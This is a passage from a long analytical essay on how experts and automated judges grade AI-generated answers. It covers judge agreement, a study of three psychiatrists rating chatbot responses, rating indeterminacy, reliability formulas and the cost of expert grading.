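| Pairs of reports | 600 | 60 | 75 |
| Experts per question | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated judge agrees with expert | 51.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Tau-b for single reports | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The 55.0% agreement between the study's experts comes entirely from the random setting, where the judges had no special connection to the questions. It is therefore weak evidence of whether two deep-experts would agree.

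Hwang and colleagues conclude that an automated judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot yet reproduce a deep-expert's assessment. Their main evidence is that the judge agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of pairs (39 of 60) and with deep-experts on 57.3% (43 of 75). Six more agreements with deep-experts would have closed the gap. If every pair is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points higher agreement with deep-experts to 24 points higher with near-experts. The real uncertainty is larger, because each ranking of three reports produces three pairs that are not independent, and only a handful of people did the ranking.

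The two settings differed in more than depth of expertise. The questions were different, and the deep-expert setting had an additional judge, the mathematician. In that setting, the researchers also replaced Elicit, one of the six systems, with Falcon because they could not get access to Elicit. In the random setting, leaving out Elicit raised the automated judge's agreement with experts from 51.6% to 58.9%. Its absence might have raised agreement with the deep-experts too, in which case the swap hid part of a real gap between the settings. It is impossible to tell without knowing how the experts and the automated judge differed over Falcon.

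The other results do not consistently support the conclusion either. Near-experts agreed with the automated judge more than randomly assigned judges did, so more expertise did not always reduce agreement. But the near-experts, unlike the randomly assigned judges, rated each report on the benchmark's four measures before ranking it, which complicates the comparison. Deep-experts agreed with the automated judge more often than near-experts did about which paragraphs were irrelevant (54.7% against 43.3%), but less often about whether citations fully supported the claims (53.3% against 63.3%). Each of these gaps is also within sampling error.

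Better evidence comes from a follow-up on whether experts keep their verdicts when an automated judge disagrees. The researchers took the ten questions with the most disagreement from each setting and showed the experts 151 relevance verdicts that differed from their own, with the automated judge's reasons where available. The experts could keep their verdict, switch to the automated judge's or call the difference subjective. Both groups kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often than deep-experts, who more often called the difference subjective.

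The researchers report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.004). Their test treats the 151 disagreements as independent, though they came from 20 reports and at most five people, so the p-value overstates the evidence. It still seems plausible that someone outside the exact topic is easier to persuade with a fluent explanation. Deep-experts may have resisted because they knew the topic better, or because they were more attached to their opinions about questions they had written themselves.

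Treating these deep-experts as askers is also a problem because Hwang and colleagues told them to write about topics they already knew thoroughly, so they had little need for an answer. They knew what a good report should contain, much as an examiner does, unlike the student stuck on the failed lung experiment. Chouldechova and Mease's searchers had a real need but no particular expertise. A study could separate need from expertise by having a real asker and an equally expert colleague judge the same responses to the same question. Bailey and colleagues made roughly this comparison for search, between gold and silver judges.

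### Researchers who had already answered the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks, could not look up the original findings because they were not public. They ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and wrote their own papers. People who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

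One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles what a model was built to handle. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers scored 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts and objected to poorly motivated experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and impenetrable writing.

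The reviewers also recognized that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, which an outsider would have missed. The agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. David Africa, one of the reviewers, watched the hypotheses become narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded each one.

Rejecting the papers took no special knowledge. Both were over the conference's page limit, which alone would have ruled them out, and the agents' built-in automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. But it usually gave a "Weak Reject" and listed the most damaging flaws among many minor ones, so the agents treated them all as similarly important. The authors mainly added a judgment of which flaws were fatal.

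Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The papers seem to have been bad enough that these possible biases did not change the verdict. Such biases would matter more for a competent paper that took a different approach from the reviewers' own. Two papers are too few to show how experts would judge better answers to their own questions, although the team has published the agent's paper and logs for one question so that other experts can judge for themselves.

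### Can the asker be wrong?

Most questions have only one asker, so there is nobody to compare the asker's verdict with. Researchers can calculate how well the asker agrees with other experts, but low agreement could mean that the asker knows something the others don't or that the asker is careless. An asker's scores could be as noisy as a single surgeon's in the study by Kara and Işık, and researchers couldn't tell from one set of verdicts. A research team is a partial exception, because several people share its question and could score a response separately before discussing it.

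Another option is to have the same person judge again. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, the researchers wrote the search topics and served as gold judges, while two bronze judges marked the same pages. The researchers later rejudged 218 pages that they had called irrelevant but both bronze judges had called relevant, with at least one rating them highly relevant. They changed their minds about 102 (47%) and often remarked that they did not know how they had missed the page.

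The 218 pages were the ones most likely to contain mistakes, so this is not the gold judges' overall error rate. The researchers also knew why they were looking again, and had about ten pages per topic to read instead of more than 200. But the topics were simple, such as the price of a games console, and an asker reading a long technical report would have more chances to miss things.

A careful outsider can judge more consistently than the person who asked. Sakai and colleagues split their topics in half and compared the system rankings from the two halves. On one measure, the average tau was 0.51 with judgments from professional labellers, 0.37 with judgments from the people who wrote the topics, and 0.26 with judgments from students working part-time. The labellers could have been consistent but wrong, for example by misreading the same topics in the same way, but the gap between them and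 the students suggests that training and motivation matter at least as much as having written the topic.

Askers may also reward a response for confirming what they already believe. If the student is convinced that the lung result is real, she may score a summary that presents it as settled higher than one that reports the failed replications. *EXPERTQA* had no safeguard against this, because the person who asked also decided which claims were correct. A second specialist could check the claims while the asker judges whether the answer is useful. That costs more, and the two verdicts may still conflict when the asker finds a false claim useful.

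Finally, askers may know what they want to learn about without knowing what a useful answer must include. The pharmacist can confirm that she asked for a page on storage temperatures. But she may not realize that the ward staff also need to know whether they can refreeze a delivery until one thaws too early.

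## Why experts disagree when the task itself is ill-defined

People often learn what a task requires only after they have started it, like the pharmacist who learns what her page should have covered only when a delivery thaws. In his 1973 paper, Herbert Simon's main example of an ill structured problem was an architect designing a house. The architect starts without a fixed test of a good house and thinks of many requirements only while designing it. For example, the architect may not consider where the family will eat until sketching the kitchen. Because some of the goals emerge during the work, a judge cannot look them all up beforehand.

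Stating the audience does not remove this difficulty. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to infer the speaker's meaning, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Naming the reader makes an instruction less ambiguous, but words like "useful", "thorough" and "safe" remain just as vague. Two specialists who know the student must choose a carrier may still disagree about whether a useful summary should recommend one based on mouse data.

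For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Fangyuan Xu and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain each choice. The experts cared about completeness as well as accuracy, and none of the automatic measures the researchers tested predicted their preferences. Xu and colleagues recommended scoring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of giving each answer a single overall score.

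The models in that study are long out of date, but the advice is still common. Three psychiatrists who scored each quality separately still disagreed on every one, which suggests that experts don't disagree only because they weigh the same qualities differently.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four language models each answer 90 invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages covered ten kinds of risk, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or supporting continued drinking. Within each kind, the researchers varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the person described them.

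The psychiatrists, whom the paper calls A, B and C, each scored all 360 responses on eight factors without knowing which model had written each one. Each factor had a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every level. Before starting, the three spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their disagreements. They then worked alone and produced 8,640 scores in total. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

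The first two columns of figures in the table give intraclass correlations (ICCs) for one psychiatrist's scores and for the average of all three. The last three columns give each psychiatrist's mean score.

| Factor | ICC, one judge | ICC, average of three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
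| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every single-judge ICC falls below that. Averaging three judges' scores raises the ICC, but not to 0.60, the usual threshold for "good". The ICCs are low partly because most scores were high and the psychiatrists differed in strictness.

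Psychiatrists also often disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement between raters (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

The researchers also measured how far the three scores for a response typically lay from their average. The gap was largest for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was smallest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD (0.461). The hallucination figure is slightly higher than the suicide figure, although the abstract puts suicide and self-harm first.

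These differences are smaller than they may sound. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a gap of 0.44, scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67, and all ten kinds of risk fall between those two cases. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the researchers compared one of the most disputed topics with the least disputed of ten, and picking extremes makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. The individual responses provide better support, since seven of the ten most disputed ones concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up only a fifth of the total.

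### A score of 2 for nearly everything

The most striking disagreement was over boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI and when to see a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2. A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

In the interviews, C said that a response earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C was surprised that few did. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

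Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. This is misleading, because one strict judge is enough to make alpha negative. If two judges always gave 4 and a third always gave 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no judge rated any response above another. The ICC for boundaries was low but positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists agreed weakly on how to rank the responses but differed over what counts as acceptable.

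The wording of the scale probably added to the disagreement. Level 2 is for responses that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 is for responses that state their role clearly and recommend professional care when needed. A response that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. C gave such responses a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and A gave them a 4 for the referral. C's reading seems closer to the scale's wording.

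### Three clinical outlooks

Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three coherent outlooks. Expert A put safety first, asking whether a response could hurt someone, and usually passed responses that were harmless but limited. Expert B wanted the user to seek help, and thought a safe response could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Expert C stressed culture and the user's circumstances, and objected to responses that ignored how little information an AI has about either.

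This account fits the boundaries scores well but the harm scores badly. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the most potential for harm, because they take high scores on the two harm factors to mean more harm. But on their scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 therefore mean that C saw the least potential for harm of the three, including the safety-first psychiatrist. C may well have had a consistent outlook, but it wasn't the one the paper describes.

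The eight factors were also less distinct than they appear. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, as if B had based both on one overall impression. For C, the correlation was 0.051, but C's boundaries scores varied so little that they could hardly correlate with anything.

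Some of the disagreement may come from missing context rather than different outlooks. B said that scoring meant imagining who would receive the response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The study gave the psychiatrists a single message with no history, so we can't tell whether they applied different standards or imagined different patients. Giving all three the same detailed case notes would have helped.

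The study is also limited to one field and to three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, who judged single replies to messages the researchers had made up. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effect of outlook can't be separated from that of the individual. Another safety-first psychiatrist might have scored boundaries as C did. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

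### Stated standards and actual scores

If experts' outlooks explain their scores, their own accounts of their standards should help predict those scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts who had scored computer-generated business proposals based on patents on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three of the experts were language-processing researchers and six worked in the IT industry.

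The researchers later asked the experts about their background, how they scored each quality, and why they would give certain scores to example proposals. They then adjusted a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to imitate each expert. The model succeeded only if it gave exactly the expert's score.

When the adjustment used only the expert's background and a few scored examples, the model matched 20% to 39% of each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points, and more accurate for only one. When the reasons were added as well, the model was still less accurate for seven of the nine than with the background and examples alone.

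Lin and colleagues suggest that much of expert judgement is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully put it into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. Both explanations are plausible, and both are reasons to be cautious about the psychiatrists' interviews, which also took place after the scoring.

But the low agreement may be due to the model. It matched the experts' scores only 4% of the time on innovativeness and 6% of the time on whether the proposal met a real need, while random guessing on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time. A model that does worse than chance is probably using the wrong part of the scale, so its results are weak evidence about whether the experts' standards can be put into words. The researchers did not test a larger or newer model.

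Lin and colleagues also argue that qualities visible in the proposal's text are easier to imitate than those that need outside knowledge or a value judgement. Market size is an exception, because the model matched 34% of those scores even though the researchers had listed it among the qualities that often need outside knowledge.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Someone scoring a summary may think that both a 3 and a 4 are fair but enter the 4 because the form accepts only one number. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. It occurs when the criteria have several valid interpretations, so a judge may consider more than one rating correct. A *forced choice* hides it by allowing only one rating, while a *response set* lets the judge select every rating that seems reasonable.

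An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out the formal model. For a given response, let θ be the share of judges who would settle on each response set after careful thought. The matrix E gives the chance that a judge reports a different set by mistake. The matrix F gives the chance that a judge with a particular set picks each rating when only one is allowed. The ratings that researchers observe are then

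O = F × E × θ

Suppose specialists have to say whether each of two mRNA summaries is good enough for the student. None of them makes mistakes, so E has no effect, and those who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable choose "yes" half the time.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Yes" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary 1** | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
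| **Summary 2** | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% + half of 60% = 60% |

The forced choice makes the summaries look identical. Each gets 60% "yes", and two random judges would disagree about either of them 48% of the time. But 40% of the judges firmly reject the first summary, and only 10% firmly reject the second. The judges are divided over the first summary, though most could accept either verdict on the second.

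The forced result can also change while the judges' opinions stay the same. If the instructions stress caution, judges who find both answers reasonable might pick "yes" only one time in ten, and the second summary's share would fall from 60% to 36%.

People and models may resolve the ambiguity in an ill-defined task differently, which matters when choosing an automated judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

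In the model, every judge makes mistakes at the same rate and settles doubts in the same way. This seems unlikely for experts, since only some of them habitually give a response the benefit of the doubt. Response sets also help only if experts will admit that a rating they would not choose is still reasonable. C's comments suggest that C would have ticked only 2 for most of the boundaries scores. A response set would then have recorded the dispute with A more clearly, but would not have resolved it.

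### Error or a difference of standards

Researchers usually combine scores by averaging or majority vote. This makes sense if the judges are trying to measure the same thing and err in different directions. Experts do make such errors. Sakai and colleagues reversed many of their own disputed verdicts when they looked again, and the experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues seldom kept a verdict that the automated judge contradicted. An expert can also nearly always find a principled reason for a hasty score afterwards. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs some way to combine opinions.

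Others argue that averaging loses information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made this case in the 2010s with their CrowdTruth approach, which treats disagreement between annotators as a possible sign of ambiguity in the material. Jafari and colleagues apply the argument to experts. On the boundaries scale, the average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, which describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, although neither psychiatrist judged the response that way.

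Jafari and colleagues also call averaging a policy choice. C's strict standard might protect users from relying too much on a chatbot but drive away people who have no other support. A's lenient standard might keep those people talking but leave them unsure what the chatbot is for. Averaging balances these harms in a way that no one has decided is right.

The two sides can both be right about different factors in the same study, so the useful question is how to tell which case applies. It helps to think of a score as the sum of four parts:

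score = quality of the response + the judge's general strictness + the judge's view of this particular response + error

If each judge scores each response only once, nobody can separate the last two parts, because a psychiatrist who dislikes a response on principle can give it the same score as one who misread it.

Having judges rescore the same responses some months later can show whether they disagree because their scoring is inconsistent or because they hold stable, different views. Suppose two judges typically differ by a point. If each also differs from their own earlier score by a point, error or a change of mind could account for all of the disagreement. If they nearly always repeat their earlier score, the disagreement reflects a stable difference between the judges.

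Lin and colleagues had experts repeat their scoring after about three months. The experts kept 37.5% of their scores, lowered 25% by one point and raised 37.5% by one point. The paper does not give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts' standards shift over time, but ordinary carelessness would produce the same pattern. Jafari and colleagues collected no repeat scores, which is the biggest gap in their argument that the disagreement is a matter of principle.

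Judge A gave a higher score than judge C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. Random error would have made the two about equally common, which suggests that the disagreements were not just noise. But A could also simply be more lenient, which researchers can correct for by subtracting each judge's average score.

Disagreement is more informative when its direction changes from one factor to another. C gave the highest scores of the three on both harm factors and the lowest on boundaries and empathy. Without boundaries and empathy, C's average would be 4.01, higher than B's 3.82. Neither general strictness nor random error can explain this, so C must have applied a different standard to those factors, or at least read the scale differently.

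Interviews can show which standard an expert used, but they are more convincing if they come before the scoring. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook first. The researchers could then check the declaration against the scores. For example, someone else could mark which responses explicitly remind the user that they are talking to an AI. If C gives a 2 to the responses without this reminder and higher scores to the rest, the stated standard explains the scores.

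Recalibration means that the judges discuss their disagreements and then score new responses alone. If they now agree, they had probably misunderstood the instructions or each other. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more recalibration would have helped, since their psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes on it, and they warn that longer discussions may produce conformity instead of independent judgement. The concern is fair, but one session cannot show what a second would have achieved, particularly once A and C had seen how much they disagreed about boundaries.

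The researchers could run an easier test by changing the scale, replacing the boundaries factor with two questions, one on whether the response says it comes from an AI and one on whether it recommends professional help when needed. A and C might well agree on both. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, and whoever runs the chatbot would have to decide that.

On the present evidence, the psychiatrists had different standards for boundaries, and an unclear scale widened the gap between their scores. The same may be true of empathy, where A and C differed by 1.24 points. For correctness and relevance, the gaps were between 0.5 and 0.75 points, and without repeat scores there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement was error.

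### Studies that leave out the instructions

Readers can apply these tests only if they know what the judges had to do. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts, all from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. It checked whether each paper reported 20 details of the evaluation. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

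| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that the judges evaluated | 98% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Guidelines for the judges | 52% |
| Reasons for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| How the researchers handled disagreement | 31% |
| Steps to ensure careful judging | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |

Nearly every paper names qualities such as relevance or coherence, but about half omit the guidelines the judges used to assess them. If two judges in such a study disagree about relevance, a reader cannot tell whether they applied a clear definition differently or had no definition at all. An agreement figure does not help much, because careless judges and unclear instructions can both lower it.

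Of the 82 papers that explained how they handled disagreement, 51 used a majority vote or an average and 14 had the judges reach a consensus. Most of these researchers thus treated disagreement as error, or at least as something to remove before reporting a result.

Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on a point, however thin, so the real gaps are probably larger. But their counts are somewhat uncertain. They measured agreement between their coders on only five papers, and they report agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another. When they had a language model check whether papers included guidelines for the judges, it matched the human coders only half the time, and they left its answers to that question out of their results.

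Jafari and colleagues published their whole scale, including the description of every level, and extracts from the interviews. Readers can therefore connect C's 332 scores of 2 with the missing disclaimers, whereas from the scores alone it would look as if C had stopped reading the responses.

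## What expert grading costs in time and money

Repeat scoring, further recalibration and larger panels could all help separate error from differences in standards, but they take more of the experts' time. That time is already the main expense in most expert evaluations, which is probably why so many have few tasks and few judges.

### The cost of one round

When judges compare responses, a round of grading costs

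cost = tasks × comparisons per task × judges per comparison × hours per comparison × hourly pay

For absolute ratings, the number of responses per task replaces the number of comparisons.

Hwang and colleagues paid experts an average of $31 an hour to read three reports on a question and rank them. Each comparison took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. The main part of the study had 200 comparisons, each done by two experts, which comes to about 317 hours and $9,800, or roughly $8 each time an expert read a report. Experts needed 90 minutes per comparison when they also scored the benchmark's separate measures. At that pace, the main part would have cost $18,600.

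These sums leave out recruitment, training and the researchers' own time. They also depend on how many systems' reports each expert reads. The main part included six systems, but experts read only three reports per question, so reading all six at the same pace would have doubled the cost.

Grading time is hard to predict without a trial run. For *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), groups of reviewers each checked 50 questions and answers about long financial documents. One group took about 2 minutes per question and another took more than 11. The group with the longest documents took about 4, so document length alone does not explain the difference.

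### Paying again for each model

An answer key is a one-off cost. Suppose an expert paid the same $31 an hour needs an hour to write and check each of 200 short answers. The key costs $6,200, and a program can then mark every later model's answers for almost nothing. Someone may occasionally have to correct the key, for example when a vaccine's label changes.

Experts have to be paid again to judge free text each time a new model is released. If Hwang and colleagues added a seventh system and had two experts read each of its 200 reports beside an existing one, the grading would cost about $6,500, assuming that two reports take two-thirds as long to read as three. After ten new models the total would be $65,000, whereas the answer key would still have cost $6,200.

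Grading professional work costs more. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals compared models' work with a human professional's on 220 tasks. Each model produced three responses per task and three people graded each response, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the paper's cost figures imply a wage of about $47 an hour. Grading one model would therefore cost at least $94,000 if every comparison were done in a separate sitting.

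This is a rough estimate. Having the experts rank more than two pieces of work at once would lower the cost per model, but the $47 is based on median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues say probably understate what such experienced people cost. At the same wages, the human work on all 220 tasks would cost about $79,000, which is less than the estimated cost of grading one model against it.

An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes needed to do the task. Grading the same task again was presumably quicker, because the expert already knew the request and its files. Having the same expert grade each new model therefore saves money, but that expert's tastes then affect every model's result on the task.

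Grading also gets more expensive as models become more alike, because smaller differences take more comparisons to detect. Estimating how often one model beats another to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 independent comparisons. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples that number to about 1,537. One of Hwang and colleagues' experts would cost about $16 to read two reports, so the total would rise from about $6,300 to $25,000.

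### Writing the tasks and criteria

Before anyone can grade a response, someone has to write the task and, for rubric-based tests, the criteria. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The specialists spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing a request and roughly 15 to 60 criteria, then checking three models' answers against every criterion. For 80 tasks, this comes to 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the time of reviewers, who marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

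*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per request and 65 minutes per criterion. Three people worked on each request in turn. They had strong technical backgrounds and chose areas they knew, but were not necessarily specialists. The paper doesn't break down the total, which may include the time nine annotators spent judging 303 responses.

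*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research, has only 20 papers. Each rubric took an expert several full days to write, because the expert had to understand the paper deeply and avoid inaccurate requirements. Generating responses to grade can also be expensive. One agent's 12-hour attempts cost about $400 each on average in model use.

Criteria can be reused, but someone has to apply them to each new model's responses. If a person needed one minute for each of the 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics*, grading one model would take about 43 hours and cost about $1,300 at $31 an hour. That is far cheaper than writing the criteria, though a minute is optimistic when the grader has to search a long report.

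### The price of an automated judge

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid $629 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 2,304 research reports, or about $0.27 per report. An expert in the study by Hwang and colleagues cost about 30 times as much per report and did much less work on each. Gemini checked each report against about 306 criteria, which would take a person about five hours and cost $158 at one minute per criterion.

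Writing the criteria was also cheap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced the 144 requests and 44,102 criteria for about $1,600, or less than four cents per criterion.

However, the $0.27 pays for a much narrower assessment than an expert would make. The judge checks only whether a report covers criteria taken from Wikipedia. A report on mRNA delivery could misstate a recent trial without lowering its score if none of the criteria mentioned the trial. Huang and colleagues also needed people to test the judge. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 report-criterion pairs. Each pair got two independent labels, and a third person settled disagreements. Other researchers could use those labels to test a different judge, but a new kind of task would need new labels.

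The price ratio is similar for translation. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), having a professional grade 10,000 short passages once costs about $48,920. An automated judge costs about $1,720, which is 28 times less.

### How disagreement multiplies the cost

Psychologists call the formula for the reliability of an averaged score, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), the Spearman–Brown formula. Rearranging it gives the number of judges needed to reach a target reliability R when a single judge has reliability r:

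k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Suppose r is 0.269, which falls between the psychiatrists' figures for relevance and actionability. The table gives the reliability of each panel's average and its cost for 200 three-way comparisons, at the pace and pay in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

| Judges per comparison | Reliability of the average | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 158 | $4,900 |
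| 2 | 0.424 | 317 | $9,800 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 475 | $14,700 |
| 5 | 0.648 | 792 | $24,500 |
| 11 | 0.802 | 1,742 | $54,000 |
| 25 | 0.902 | 3,958 | $122,700 |

If a single expert's reliability is 0.269, averaging the scores of three experts raises reliability to just over 0.5. Reaching 0.8 takes eleven experts, and reaching 0.9 takes 25. Few studies use close to that many. *Integrating Domain Adaptation and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Saline-Alkali Land Reclamation Planning* (2026) used 31 experts from 22 institutes to score plans for restoring salty farmland, a large panel for such a narrow field, but only five or six experts scored each set of plans. At the same single-expert reliability, the average of their scores would have a reliability of only 0.65 to 0.69.

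Adding judges makes a panel's average more stable, but doesn't bring it closer to a right answer if the judges hold different standards. The psychiatrists' boundaries scores had an r of 0.087, so by the formula, a panel would need 42 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8. If half of them scored like A and half like C, the average would be close to 3, and another panel with the same mix would reproduce it. A panel of mostly judges like C would give an equally stable average near 2.

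Extra judges can also be poor value when the aim is to compare models and not to grade single responses. If T tasks each have k judges, the random variation in a model's average is roughly

(variation between tasks + variation between judges / k) / T

Suppose verdicts vary as much between tasks as between judges on the same task, and there is money for 400 verdicts. Using two judges on each of 200 tasks leaves 50% more random variation than using one judge on each of 400, so new tasks are better than second opinions if creating them adds no expense. But tasks in *ProfBench* and *ResearchRubrics* took 10 to 28 hours each, so a second opinion that takes under an hour may be a better use of the money. If each task has only one judge, it is still important to divide the tasks among many people, because otherwise one person's preferences could decide the whole comparison.

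### Pay and the supply of experts

Pay for expert graders varies widely. *MindTailor* (2026) paid five people in South Korea with graduate training in psychology about $10.50 an hour to judge emotional-support messages. *M2-Verify* (2026) recruited 92 judges with graduate degrees through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them an average of $14 an hour. Hwang and colleagues paid more than twice that. Wang and colleagues say they often paid more per hour than full-time jobs in the same fields, because they wanted the most qualified people.

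Country and profession explain some of this spread, but pay also affects who takes part. The *M2-Verify* judges had completed about 2,500 earlier Prolific jobs on average, so they were practised at online tasks, but a busy hospital consultant would have little reason to work for $14 an hour. A low price per judgement may mean that the researchers hired near-experts, or people with a relevant degree who no longer work in the field.

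Some experts are hard to recruit even when there is money to pay them. Wang and colleagues describe professionals such as physicists with industry experience as difficult to recruit, and they limited each person to five tasks to keep the requests varied. *GDPval* required candidates to have at least four years in the occupation and to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Translation studies need native speakers of the target language who are also highly proficient in the source language, and *Beyond Prompts* notes that much of the recruitment has to start again for each language pair.

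Some studies rely on goodwill. *SurveyLens* (2026), which tests automatically written literature surveys, used 30 PhD-level experts across ten disciplines, some of whom worked unpaid as a favour to colleagues. Biology, physics and psychology had only one expert each. With one expert, a study can't measure agreement within a discipline, and if that expert has unusual tastes, those tastes become the standard for the discipline.

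Other studies use the experts they have but ask them to judge less. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, all with a background in AI, assessed surveys on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. They judged qualities such as organisation and use of the literature, and did not have to check every technical claim. This is a sensible division of labour, and the paper discloses it, but a high score from this panel is weak evidence that a survey on a topic such as lung delivery is correct.

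The supply of qualified graders shrinks as the question gets narrower. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 2,000 people could judge a general summary of mRNA delivery, 100 know the research on delivery to the lungs well, and 20 know the experiment that other laboratories failed to repeat. Some of those 20 ran the experiment or one of the failed replications, so they have a stake in the verdict. Others are busy or work for a competitor, so there may not be eleven independent judges to hire at any price.

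When the grade depends on what the asker wanted, the asker is usually the only suitable judge. Paying the student to score her summary again might catch a careless slip, but if she wrongly believes the lung result is sound, she will probably repeat the mistake.

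## Comparing a response with a professional's work and testing it in use

In some evaluations, such as OpenAI's GDPval, an expert compares a model's response with a professional's finished work, called the *reference deliverable*. The expert reads the request and both pieces of work, without knowing which is which, and says which is better. Nobody has to define a good legal memo or care plan beforehand, though each expert still applies some private standard when choosing.

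### Tasks made from real work

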